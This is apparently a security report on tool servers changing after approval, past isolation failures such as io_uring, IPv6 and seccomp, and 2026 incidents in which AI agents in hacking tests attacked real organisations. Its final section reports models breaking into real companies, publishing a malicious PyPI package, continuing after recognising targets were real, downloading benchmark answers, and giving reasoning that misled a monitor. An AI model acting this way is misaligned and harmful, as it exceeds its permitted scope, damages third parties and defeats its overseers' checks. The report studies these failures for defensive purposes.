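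Kraishan's percentages leave out more than half of the registry, because those servers have only one published version and so can't be checked for changes. With them included, about one in seven servers rewrote its description over eleven months, compared with one in twelve over Bharti's three months. The longer period plausibly explains the remaining difference. Bharti's figure for changes of any kind is slightly higher than Kraishan's despite the shorter period, probably because it also counts routine version updates.

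Changes cluster just as faults do. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed often enough, 75.2% never changed any tracked field, while the most active 5% produced 61.2% of all changes. The compounding formula also fails when applied to days instead of tools. Compounding the average daily rate of about 1.5% predicts that 35.8% of servers will have changed after 30 days, but only 11.9% had. A few servers that change constantly raise the average rate, but each counts only once toward the share that has changed.

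New servers change most often. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their first appearance and found that the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 by the tenth week. Kraishan found that, among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days and the median gap between changed versions was one day. Kraishan concludes that the review a user performs at installation typically describes a server that has already changed, but this applies only to servers that change and to users who install them on the day of publication. Still, these findings suggest waiting a few weeks before approving a new server.

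The most worrying change in the census is a server moving to a different host under the same name. Kraishan found 370 servers whose remote address had moved this way, which is 4.16% of the servers with several versions and 1.7% of the registry. The share among remote servers must be higher than 1.7%, because many entries have no remote address. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. If an allowlist identifies servers by name, its entry stays the same even when the agent's data starts going to another machine.

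Servers that changed silently were also more likely to have severe weaknesses. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and available code, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with such a finding divided by the number without one, so this is not quite the same as being three times as likely to have one.

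The association doesn't show that changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that poorly organised projects produce both. Code size might also explain some of it, because larger projects gave the scanner more chances to match, and Kraishan's model of code size and age did not include silent change. The high-severity findings in this comparison include the scanner's false alarms. A history of silent changes is still a reason to look more closely at a server, and anyone can check for one in the registry without the source code.

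### Why approval at installation goes out of date

Whoever approves a tool judges its description, and perhaps its code, as it stands that day. An operator can pin a local package to the reviewed version, but can't do this with a remote server. Afsar found that the share of registry entries offering only a remote server rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between 14 July and 22 August 2026.

The registry can't reveal most changes in behaviour. Each entry describes a server in at most 100 characters, and none of the 72,606 version records Kraishan collected contained tool definitions. A server whose tools began deleting files would still count as unchanged in both registry studies if its entry stayed the same. For this reason, Bharti warns against treating the stable three-quarters of servers as safe.

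In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly called 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, with the servers' versions pinned, and compared the responses with those recorded at the start. Seven tools responded differently, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. Pinning a server's version doesn't necessarily pin the other packages it installs or the online services it calls, so changes in either could explain the different responses. Some changes may be legitimate, and 16 servers are too few to estimate a rate for the whole registry. But the study shows that a tool's behaviour can change while its server's version stays the same.

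A changed tool can also do damage without making the agent fail. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks in which a server kept its approved description but altered what its tools returned. The altered results affected 15 of the tasks, and nine when the researchers compared each tool's responses with a trusted record before use. The agent's success rate was the same in both conditions, so an operator who monitored only whether tasks were completed would have missed the problem. The comparison can miss a change that the test inputs don't trigger, and it can't detect a tool that returns the right answer while secretly sending data elsewhere.

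Bharti runs a commercial service that judges servers by their registry descriptions, and checked 18,543 of its current verdicts against the registry. In 747 cases (4.03%), the verdict applied to text the publisher no longer used. The publisher had changed the text after the review in 368 of these cases. In the other 379, the service had read an old copy, so the verdict was out of date from the start.

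Expiry dates would have caught few of them, since only 13 of the 747 verdicts had expired. Rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past also works poorly. If a reviewer used past description changes to choose 5% of servers for rechecking, the selection would include about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed. That share falls to only about 10% when servers that arrived after the selection are also counted.

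Bharti instead recommends storing a fingerprint of the text behind each approval and reviewing the server again whenever the fingerprint no longer matches, with a periodic check of the whole catalogue as a backstop. About 39 descriptions change each day across the registry, which an automated service can handle. Bharti sells such a service, but the data behind the recommendation are public. The method detects changes only in text that the reviewer can see, so if a remote server's owner changes what a tool does but not its description, the fingerprint still matches and the old approval stays in force.

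## How changed conventions broke earlier isolation schemes

Tool servers that change after approval are a new instance of an old problem. Operating systems, firewalls and browsers have all relied on behavior in other software that later changed, and many of these cases are old enough to show how well attempted repairs worked. In seven of the eight cases below, a limit covered less than its owner thought, because other software gained a path that the filter didn't check, a name came to mean something else, or the limit needed cooperation that nobody had secured. In the eighth, the limit held but broke harmless programs.

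This section includes all eight cases because something failed in each. They show how conventions stop holding and who notices, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the filters whose assumptions still hold.

### A new path outside the filter

Linux programs open files and network connections through system calls, and a kernel feature called seccomp lets a sandbox block some of these calls. A seccomp rule against an operation assumes that programs can perform it only through the system calls the rule covers. In 2019 Linux added io_uring, an interface designed for speed that lets a program put requests in a queue it shares with the kernel. The kernel carries out these requests without a separate system call for each one, and seccomp doesn't check them. Older rules still block the calls they list, but programs can now get some of the same results through io_uring.

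Google restricted io_uring, a fairly new part of the Linux kernel, in 2023, citing its exploitable bugs rather than its use to avoid filters. Google pays researchers who demonstrate working attacks on the kernel. *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) reported that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring. Google had paid about $1 million for these, compared with $1.8 million for all submissions since the programme began. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences used io_uring. These figures don't measure how often programs used io_uring to avoid a filter. They also don't measure its share of all kernel bugs, because researchers competing for rewards of up to $133,337 will look wherever bugs seem easiest to find.

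The fix was to block io_uring entirely. A sandbox can't pick out individual requests, but it can refuse the system call that sets up the queue. Android's filter does this for apps. Google also disabled io_uring in ChromeOS and on its production servers, and was considering disabling it by default in GKE Autopilot, a service that runs customers' containers. It judged the interface "safe only for use by trusted components". Io_uring is still part of Linux, so other operators have to decide for themselves whether to block it. According to trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls*, the kernel now has a switch that blocks new queues, and its audit system has separate rules for recording some io_uring operations.

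Firewalls developed a similar gap when the internet adopted a second addressing system, IPv6. Administrators who wrote rules for IPv4 assumed it was the only way to reach a machine. IPv6 gave many machines another address, sometimes without anyone configuring it, and IPv4 rules don't apply to traffic sent there. Czyz, Luckie and colleagues measured how often the two sets of rules differed in *Don't Forget to Lock the Back Door!* (2016). In early 2015, they tried to reach common services over both IPv4 and IPv6 on 25,000 routers and 520,000 servers that had both kinds of address.

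They found that 26% of the routers and 26% of the servers offered at least one service over IPv6 that was unreachable over IPv4. On 18% of the routers and 17% of the servers, at least one service was reachable over IPv4 but not IPv6, which can happen simply because a program doesn't listen for IPv6 connections by default. SSH and Telnet, which are among the most sensitive services on a router because administrators use them to control it remotely, were reachable on 166% and 156% more routers, respectively, over IPv6 than over IPv4.

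One European hosting company skews the overall figure for servers. About 92,000 of its servers offered encrypted web pages only over IPv6. The company didn't answer the researchers' questions, so it is unclear whether this was deliberate. Without those machines, the share of servers with a service open only over IPv6 falls from 26% to about 10%. A few companies also influence the figure for routers, about half of which belonged to ten operators.

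The best evidence that these differences were mistakes comes from the operators themselves. Czyz and colleagues reached twelve of them. All twelve said the extra openness was unintentional, and ten started to fix it immediately. These operators chose to answer, so they aren't a random sample. But the differences tended to run through whole networks, which suggests that someone had left out an entire policy rather than mistyped a single rule. The researchers also tested the belief that IPv6 has too many addresses for an attacker to search, and found that operators number their machines predictably enough to make many of them easy to find.

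To fix this, each operator has to write a second set of rules that matches the first. The study measured incoming connections in 2015, so it gives no error rate for the egress rules around an agent today. A list of the assumptions behind such rules should still include one about each addressing system the sandbox can use.

Encrypting Domain Name System (DNS) lookups hid information that network filters needed. Before a program contacts a website, it uses DNS to look up the site's numeric address. Programs customarily sent these lookups unencrypted to a server that the local network chose, so a school or company could block a site by refusing to answer for its name. DNS over HTTPS (DoH) lets a program encrypt its lookups and send them to a server it chooses. DoH is designed to stop the network from reading or altering lookups, and DNS filters work by doing those things.

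Mozilla turned DoH on by default for some Firefox users but gave network operators a way to turn it off. Mozilla's *Canary domain* explains that Firefox looks up a special name through the local DNS server and turns DoH off if the server returns no address. Firefox ignores this signal if the user turned DoH on deliberately. Mozilla's *Security/DNS Over HTTPS/Heuristics* describes further checks for parental controls and company settings, which Firefox runs when it starts and whenever the network changes.

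Evidence of how the signal works in practice comes from individual reports. A user called trolley set it up, saw Firefox 73 keep using DoH, and found that this was because they had earlier turned DoH on themselves. The documentation for the pfSense firewall stated that Firefox disables DoH if it can't resolve the special name, and a reader had to point out that this omits the exception for users who have chosen to turn DoH on. An administrator who relied on the original sentence would have thought the limit was stronger than it was.

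Some network experts thought the signal shouldn't exist. In NANOG's *This DNS over HTTP thing*, a 2019 discussion on a mailing list for network operators, one participant objected that it lets "the very party you don't trust" switch off a protection. The objection is hard to answer because a parent's filter and a hostile café network can send the same signal. Mozilla called the signal a limited-time measure until a standards body adopted a better one. The signal is also a convention itself, since other programs can use DoH without checking for it.

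### A name that changed meaning

Companies often give their internal machines names with a made-up ending in place of .com or .org. They assume that no public domain will ever use that ending. As long as they are right, a lookup for such a name can succeed only inside the company. But the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which decides what public endings exist, has added more than a thousand since 2013. If a new ending matches a company's private one, a name that leads to an internal machine from the office can lead to a stranger's server from anywhere else.

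The evidence of harm is weaker here than for IPv6. Murphy's *It's official, .internal is blocked forever* (2024) mentions a risk of name collisions and leaked data but doesn't count any losses. ICANN's security advisers said in a 2020 statement, reprinted by SAMENA Council, that many companies and device makers used private domain endings that did not exist publicly. CircleID's *ICANN proposes exclusive TLD .internal for private use* (2024) says this uncoordinated use causes problems for DNS servers.

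The advisers recommended reserving one ending for private use. It had to be short, memorable, meaningful and different enough from existing endings to avoid confusion. An assessment covering the six official UN languages left two candidates, .private and .internal. ICANN's *Technical Committee Activities Report* (2024) dates the recommendation to 18 September 2020 and the decision to 29 July 2024, when the board permanently reserved .internal. The process took almost four years, although it required no new technology and nobody had to give up an existing public name.

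Reserving .internal is a stronger repair than Firefox's signal, because ICANN controls whether the ending becomes public and has committed never to let that happen. But it protects only the people who use .internal. McConachie (2024), in *INTERNAL*, a set of ICANN slides, hoped that administrators would gradually move to it from the "myriad other names" they were using. Until they do, their networks depend on nobody creating a public domain with the same ending, and so does any agent's allowlist that trusts every name with that ending.

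Browsers use names to decide which pages may share data. Only pages from the same site can share cookies, the small records that keep a user logged in. A browser therefore has to treat maps.google.com and www.google.com as one site but keep google.co.uk apart from yahoo.co.uk. Nobody can write a rule that does this from the names alone, so in 2007 Mozilla started the Public Suffix List, a file of endings, such as co.uk, under which different owners can register names. Nielsen (2026), in *The Public Suffix List is “just a list”*, quotes a developer who found it hard to believe that "important parts of internet infrastructure" still consist of a text file kept by volunteers.

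The Public Suffix List grew from 2,447 entries in 2007 to 9,368 in October 2022, and its maintainers publish a new version several times a month. Yet programmers who copy the list into their software assume the copy will stay accurate. *A First Look at the Privacy Harms of the Public Suffix List* (McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues, 2023) found 273 public projects on GitHub that contained the list.

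| How the project got the list | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed copy with no means of updating it | 68 | 24.9% |
| A copy that the software tries to update | 35 | 12.8% |
| Through a library that somebody else maintains | 170 | 62.3% |

Of the 68 projects with a fixed copy of the list, 43 used it in normal operation, and most of the rest used it only for tests. The median fixed copy was 825 days old. Software that tries to update its list is safer, but it goes back to the old copy if the update fails. The researchers searched public projects for one particular filename, so they will have missed other software that uses the list.

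To estimate the effect, the researchers applied old versions of the list to the names in 498 million web requests from July 2022. The outdated copies were missing 1,313 endings in total and put 50,750 hostnames in the wrong site. An outdated copy usually merges sites that have different owners, so a password manager might offer to fill in a user's password on a stranger's page. The server software of Bitwarden, a popular password manager, contained a copy that was 1,596 days old and misplaced 36,326 hostnames. These figures measure potential harm, as the researchers didn't look for stolen passwords or cookies.

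The age of a copy is only a rough guide to how many errors it causes. One project's 664-day-old copy misplaced 9,236 hostnames, while another's 746-day-old copy misplaced 21,494. The maintainers evidently added at least one heavily used ending in the 82 days between those versions. So an operator who sets a maximum age for a list is guessing how much the list will change in that time.

The list can also be incomplete at its source, because domain owners have to ask for their endings to be added. In *Public Suffix List Problems*, Sleevi (2019), one of the list's maintainers, advises against building new security or privacy boundaries on it. Unangst (2019) quotes Sleevi's observation that many hosting providers discovered the list only because Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates to websites, began using it to limit requests. Until then, those providers hadn't known that one customer's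 site could interfere with another's cookies.

McQuistin and colleagues tried to notify the maintainers of all 43 projects, but each project has to repair its own copy. In May 2025 Peter Snyder, who co-wrote the study, posted as pes10k (2025) in support of a proposal for browsers to give other software access to a correct version, so that developers of browser extensions and web pages would have no reason to include their own. It was still only a proposal, and it would not help software that runs outside a browser.

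### Cooperation that was never assured

In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, which made browsing seem faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Its designers relied on the convention that GET requests change nothing. Many web applications broke this convention by using ordinary links to delete things. Their developers assumed that only people would follow links behind a login page. Search engines' crawlers had no passwords, so this assumption had held. Web Accelerator ran on the user's own computer, where the user was already logged in, so it could follow those links too.

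*Google Web Accelerator* (Jason, 2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, describes the result. Users of Backpack, one of the company's products, complained that their pages were disappearing. The company found that Web Accelerator was following the links that deleted them. Backpack asked users to confirm a deletion, but the confirmation appeared only when somebody clicked the link, so it didn't stop a program that fetched the address directly. In the comments, one reader blamed Web Accelerator for deleting sales leads from a company database. Nobody seems to have counted the total losses.

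Developers had already been warned about links that delete data. ImperialViolet (2005), whose author worked at Google, recalls an early website that had a link on every page for deleting that page. Google's crawler followed the links and deleted the pages, and the owner had to ask Google for the site's contents back. By this account, developers kept using links to delete things but moved those links behind login pages, where crawlers couldn't reach them.

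Developers argued over who was at fault. Under the HTTP standard of the time, GET requests SHOULD NOT do anything except retrieve information. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that SHOULD NOT, in internet standards, allows exceptions for valid reasons. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had considered a login page reason enough for an exception, and that Google had ignored how people actually built websites. Others replied that a site that deletes data in response to a GET request is broken. The wording was loose enough that developers on both sides could believe they were following the standard, which is a good reason not to base a guarantee on it.

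37signals tried two repairs. It first refused any request with the header that Web Accelerator used to mark prefetches. Within a day or so, it also stopped using GET requests to change data in Backpack, as Hansson (DHH) reported on 7 May in *Google*, a post on his own site. Sites that made only the first repair relied on Google to keep sending the header. Andrews reported in *Google Web Accelerator* that a new version, released that October, no longer sent it.

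The Java Security Manager depended on the cooperation of far more programmers. It dates from the first version of Java, when browsers ran applets, which were small Java programs from websites. The Security Manager was supposed to keep applets away from the user's files and network, but it could not intercept operations itself, so every library method that opened a file or a connection had to call it first to check permission. *JEP 411*, the proposal to retire it (Mullan, 2021), explains that this was feasible because the first version had only eight packages of core libraries.

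Java's libraries then grew enormously. Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that more than 1,000 methods eventually had to check for permission, and at least 1,200 others had to claim extra privileges for themselves. For example, a program without permission to read files could still get the local time, but only because the time library used its own permission to read the time-zone database. A mistake in any of these methods could leave a security gap or break a harmless program, so the maintainers had to review every change to them.

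Application developers also had to cooperate. From Java 1.2, the Security Manager could treat all code as untrusted, including programs the user had installed. To restrict one kind of access, such as reading files outside a certain folder, a developer had to list every other permission the program needed. The developer usually had to grant a library's permissions to the application that used it, too. Few developers tried, and most of those who did gave their code every permission, which removed the protection.

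This account comes from the people who maintained the Security Manager and wanted to stop, and they cite their own experience, not a survey. They did run a rough test of demand: in 2021, Java 17 began to print a warning whenever someone used the Security Manager, and the maintainers saw hardly any discussion of it. Several projects that had supported the Security Manager, including the web server Tomcat, dropped that support. Mullan also noted that the Security Manager couldn't address 19 of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list, so by then even perfect cooperation would have left most of those risks in place.

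Java 18 stopped programs from installing a Security Manager while running unless the user had allowed it, and JDK 24 disabled it permanently. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* says that a future release will remove the rest of its programming interface. If an operator tries to enable it at start-up in JDK 24, the program exits with an error, so operators who still depend on it will notice the change.

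Mullan and Buckley recommend containers, hypervisors and operating-system controls, which restrict a whole program whether or not its libraries cooperate. Unlike the Security Manager, they don't give different parts of the same program different permissions. Elasticsearch, a search engine, had always used the Security Manager as a second line of defence, and its developers built their own substitute, called Entitlements. It lets code call certain Java methods only if that code has a matching policy (ldematte, 2025). Elasticsearch's developers now have to keep those checks complete themselves as Java changes.

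### An allowlist that broke harmless programs

Docker applies a seccomp filter to its containers by default. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective" and says it disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls. The filter is an allowlist, so it blocks any system call added to Linux after the filter's last update. The filter's developers assumed that programs could do without the new calls.

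Programs can usually do without a new system call if they get the right error when it's blocked. Most Linux programs make system calls through a C library, a shared collection of basic functions. When the library's developers adopt a new call, they keep the old one as a fallback for older kernels. The library tries the new call first and uses the old one if the kernel reports that the new one isn't implemented. Docker's filter instead reported that the new call wasn't permitted, so the library didn't try the old one.

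In 2021 the developers of glibc, the most widely used C library on Linux, adopted the system call clone3 for starting threads, the parallel tasks within a program. Containers with the new library and the old system-call filter could no longer start threads. A bug report on Pagure, a code-hosting site, describes a time-keeping service that failed for this reason. In *docker blocks clone3 syscall*, dimstar reported the same fault from the automated tests of openSUSE, a version of Linux, and complained that "docker again fights against glibc".

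Another C library, musl, caused similar trouble that year when Alpine Linux began using a version that relied on a new system call for checking file access. *Release Notes for Alpine 3.14.0* lists the software versions that avoid the problem and warns that every layer of nested containers must meet the requirements. GitLab (2021) told its users to upgrade.

Container developers had already tried to prevent this kind of failure. The program that starts Docker's containers, runc, looked for the highest-numbered system call on the filter's list. Linux numbers its calls roughly in order of age, so runc assumed that any call with a higher number was newer than the list and reported it as not implemented. Then someone added call number 436 to Docker's list. Clone3 is number 435, so it no longer counted as new, and the error changed to "not permitted". In *RFC*, a discussion on the glibc mailing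 list, Weimer (2021) asked who would expect adding one call to change how another is treated.

Part of the discussion was about whether glibc or the container software should adapt. Weimer asked whether glibc should give up clone3 for the coming release. Other developers wanted the container software to change, and one commenter on Launchpad, a bug tracker, objected to container developers defining which system calls Linux has. Replying to criticism on the mailing list, a runc maintainer said that existing filters had been written for the "not permitted" error, and that changing it for all of them at once would have broken other things.

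Docker's developers didn't want to simply add clone3 to the allowlist, because it passes its options in a block of memory that a filter can't read. The older call passes them in a form that a filter can check, and Docker's policy refuses some of them. Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, therefore kept refusing clone3 in ordinary containers but changed the error to "not implemented", which makes glibc fall back to the older call. This repair came out in Docker 20.10.10 and didn't weaken the policy. The same kind of failure later returned with another new call, and developers on GitHub describe a more general solution in which filters refuse known calls as "not permitted" and report newer ones as "not implemented".

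Before the fix arrived, some people got around the problem by turning the filter off. Weimer got a failing automated job to run this way, and other developers published similar workarounds. Those containers lost the filter's protection against every call because of a problem with one. An operator who wants a control to fail closed should therefore test what ordinary programs do when it refuses them. People have less reason to remove a control if its refusal lets the program continue another way.

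### Speed, warning and repair

| Case | How quickly trouble appeared | What warned the people affected | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| io_uring | Over several years | Nothing in the filter; reports of kernel bugs drew attention to the interface | Each operator |
| IPv6 | Over years, as networks adopted it | Nothing, until somebody tested from outside | Each network operator |
| Encrypted DNS | When a browser's default changed | Mozilla's announcements | Mozilla, then each network |
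| Private names | Whenever a new public ending matched a private one | ICANN's announcements | ICANN, then each administrator |
| Public Suffix List | Gradually, with new versions several times a month | Nothing; outdated software kept running | Each project with a copy |
| Web Accelerator | Within days | Users whose pages had disappeared | Each website |
| Security Manager | Over about 25 years | Warnings from 2021, then an error | Everyone who still used it |
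| Docker's filter | Around the release of the new library | Programs that crashed | Docker's developers, then each operator |

Few of the people who made these changes were trying to defeat a control. The designers of encrypted DNS did want to stop networks from reading lookups, but the others wanted faster software, more addresses or quicker browsing. Most of the controls kept doing what they were written to do. An old test repeated after io_uring or IPv6 arrived would have given the same result, because it would have used only the old path.

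People noticed soonest when something they needed stopped working or disappeared. Docker's refusals and Web Accelerator's deletions drew complaints almost immediately, whereas outdated suffix lists stayed in use for years. The Security Manager was the only case with a long, explicit warning, which was possible because the people removing it also controlled the software it ran in. Someone who changes a remote tool server doesn't control the sandboxes that depend on it, and often makes the change without notice.

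The most durable repairs didn't depend on the other party's continued cooperation. Google could block io_uring without asking the developers who use it, and 37signals could stop deleting pages through GET requests whatever Google did next. But the prefetching header protected websites for about five months. ICANN's reservation does depend on ICANN, but ICANN is a single body that has made a public commitment. Repairs that many people have to apply separately spread slowly. The corrected Public Suffix List is free to download, but half of the static copies that McQuistin and colleagues found were more than two years old.

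## When agents left their test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Many of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent gets a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop released models from hacking, because they want to measure everything the model can do. Preventing harm outside the test then depends mostly on the boundary around it.

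Different assumptions failed in these cases, though press reports often grouped them together as escapes. OpenAI ran its own tests. The other testers in the table are Irregular and Frontier Security, which are private companies, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the UK government.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Who held it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models | The test machines could not reach the internet | Irregular and its customers | Misconfiguration |
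| The same tests | No real organisation used the fictional company's name | Irregular | Convention |
| The same tests | Agents would attack only systems that belonged to the exercise | Irregular and its customers | Convention |
| Frontier Security's test of a Moonshot model | The sandbox had no outbound connection | Frontier Security | Misconfiguration, though the cause is in dispute |
| AISI's tests of several models | Agents would use the internet only to fetch tools | AISI | Convention |
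| OpenAI's internal tests | The package server gave agents no way onto the internet | OpenAI | Software flaw |
| The same tests | Agents would use the package server only for packages | OpenAI | Convention |

### A network that both companies thought was closed

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

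Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines did have access. Anthropic calls this a misconfiguration in some places and a misunderstanding with Irregular in others, and both descriptions fit. For Irregular, the network setting was part of the mechanism (M in the earlier notation), and it was wrong. For Anthropic, the closed network was an environment assumption about another company's machines, which the prompt could not enforce.

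Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access. A developer therefore has to check whether each of Irregular's environments is closed. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with its customers. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

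The false statement in the prompt may have made the harm more likely, because an agent that believes it has no internet access has a reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the exercise.

### How the models responded to signs that their targets were real

Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs, all against the same company. It had trouble with its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three incidents. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

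Claude Mythos 5 mistook PyPI, the public registry for Python software, for a simulation and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company and leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, which it took as a sign that they were staged.

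The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours. It searched online for alternatives, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped without being told to.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a separate misconfiguration in Anthropic's software kept the command for doing so from working. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise.

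The September assessment also revised Anthropic's July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in response to only about 1%.

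The researchers also replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say that it might be real, but hardly changed what the model did. Mythos 5 gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a line of text stated explicitly that the host was on the public internet. Opus 4.7 responded to information about permission instead. In unaltered replays, it acted against the real company's site about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years left this rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

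The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first appeared, because replays suggest that luck played a large part. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. In July, Anthropic had noted that only its most recent model stopped, but warned that three incidents were too few to establish a trend.

None of the prompts said which systems were in scope, so the testers were relying on the agents to stay within the exercise as a human contestant would. Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but its later experiments give some reason to doubt this. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incident runs lasted between 10 and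 34 hours, so a statement in the original prompt would probably have been much further back. It might still work better than the reminders did, because the replays started close to harmful actions, when the model had already decided what to do. But it would be a written instruction, which fails the cooperation test.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning also depends on that reasoning being accurate. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning wrongly described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

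### A fictional company with a real domain

Irregular believed that nobody owned the company name in its scenario. It usually checks names before using them, but the check missed the matching domain, which was not widely known. The agents' instructions also gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the agents stayed there.

RFC 2606, a 1999 document in the series that includes the internet's standards, prevents this kind of collision by reserving the endings .test, .example, .invalid and .localhost, so nobody can register a public domain under them. The .test ending is for testing and .example is for documentation. The document also reserves example.com, example.net and example.org for use in examples.

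A reserved name, such as one ending in .test, helps when a lookup leaves the simulation. Suppose a test uses a made-up name ending in .com, which the simulation's own DNS server translates into the address of a fake machine. If an agent's lookup goes to the public DNS instead, and somebody has registered the name, the agent receives the address of a real machine. If the name ends in .test, the public DNS replies that it doesn't exist, so the agent receives no address.

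Reserved names also prevent convention drift. Irregular points out that a name may be unregistered when a tester writes a scenario but belong to someone a year later, so the tester has to keep checking ordinary names. Names under .test don't need repeated checks because the whole ending is reserved from public use, much as .internal is under ICANN's decision.

However, a reserved name would not have closed the network. The research model found the company it attacked by searching numeric addresses near its original target, not by name. Mythos 5 used PyPI under its real name. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked might still have been attacked, because the model had started looking for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. An agent that knows a company's name can try it with .com on the end, whatever ending the test uses. Irregular also reports that one model went to a different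 site whose name was only somewhat similar.

Testers may also avoid reserved endings because they make a scenario less realistic. A company whose website ends in .test is obviously fictional, and an agent that notices this may behave differently. Names ending in .internal would look more natural for a company's private machines, though not for its public website.

### One fault in several disclosures

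Irregular also tested models for OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration let its models reach the internet during Irregular tests that should have been isolated. OpenAI's statement, as quoted in Willison (2026), also said that a fictional target's name matched a real domain and the model exploited the real website.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a security vulnerability to get into an unnamed organisation's systems. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison (2026) attributed the access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular told BBC News this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that had already been disclosed.

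The disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta therefore show how one supplier's fault can affect several customers that had all made the same assumption about the supplier's machines. They aren't three independent pieces of evidence about how often test environments leak.

Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. This is plausible for the company name, but it conflicts with Anthropic's account of the open network. Anthropic says that its three July incidents each involved a different fictional scenario and that the January incident came from yet another challenge, so the network fault evidently extended beyond the scenario that used the company name.

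Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported a statement in which Irregular emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is accurate in the sense that the models didn't have to break through a barrier to reach the internet, but the distinction made no difference to the organisations they attacked.

The Next Web (2026) reports a milder case, in which Frontier Security was testing the defensive skills of Moonshot's model Kimi K3 in a sandbox with outbound internet access open. Instead of solving the task, the model downloaded the benchmark's answers from GitHub, but it did not hack anyone. This account comes from Frontier, not from Moonshot.

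Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, AISI's software for running such tests, and attributes the leak to the environment's network settings, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Forkast describes the technical cause as disputed. Knowing the cause would help settle who should have closed the connection. Whatever the cause, the sandbox was weaker than its operator believed, so the incident counts as a misconfiguration.

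Frontier's chief executive said Kimi K3's behaviour suggested it lacked the internal guardrails of other models. One open sandbox is weak evidence for this, especially because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did much more harm when they found an open connection.

### What 6 in 141,006 measures

Dividing 141,006 by 6 gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500 runs. This is the rate of detected harmful access among runs that could have had internet access. It would be easy to mistake it for the rate at which Anthropic's test boundaries failed, but a run counts towards the six only if three things happened. The boundary was open, the agent went through it and harmed a real system, and the reviewers found the evidence. If q is the share of reviewed runs with an open boundary, h the chance of harm in such a run, and s the chance that the review detects the harm, then on average:

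detected rate = q × h × s

Suppose the review finds every case, so that s is 1. If every boundary was open, the agents did harm in 1 of every 23,500 open runs. If only one boundary in a hundred was open, they did harm in about 1 of every 235. The detected rate is the same in both cases, so an operator can't use it to work out how often the boundary was open. Anthropic describes the set as runs in which Claude could have obtained access, which suggests that q was high, but the company hasn't published the number of open runs.

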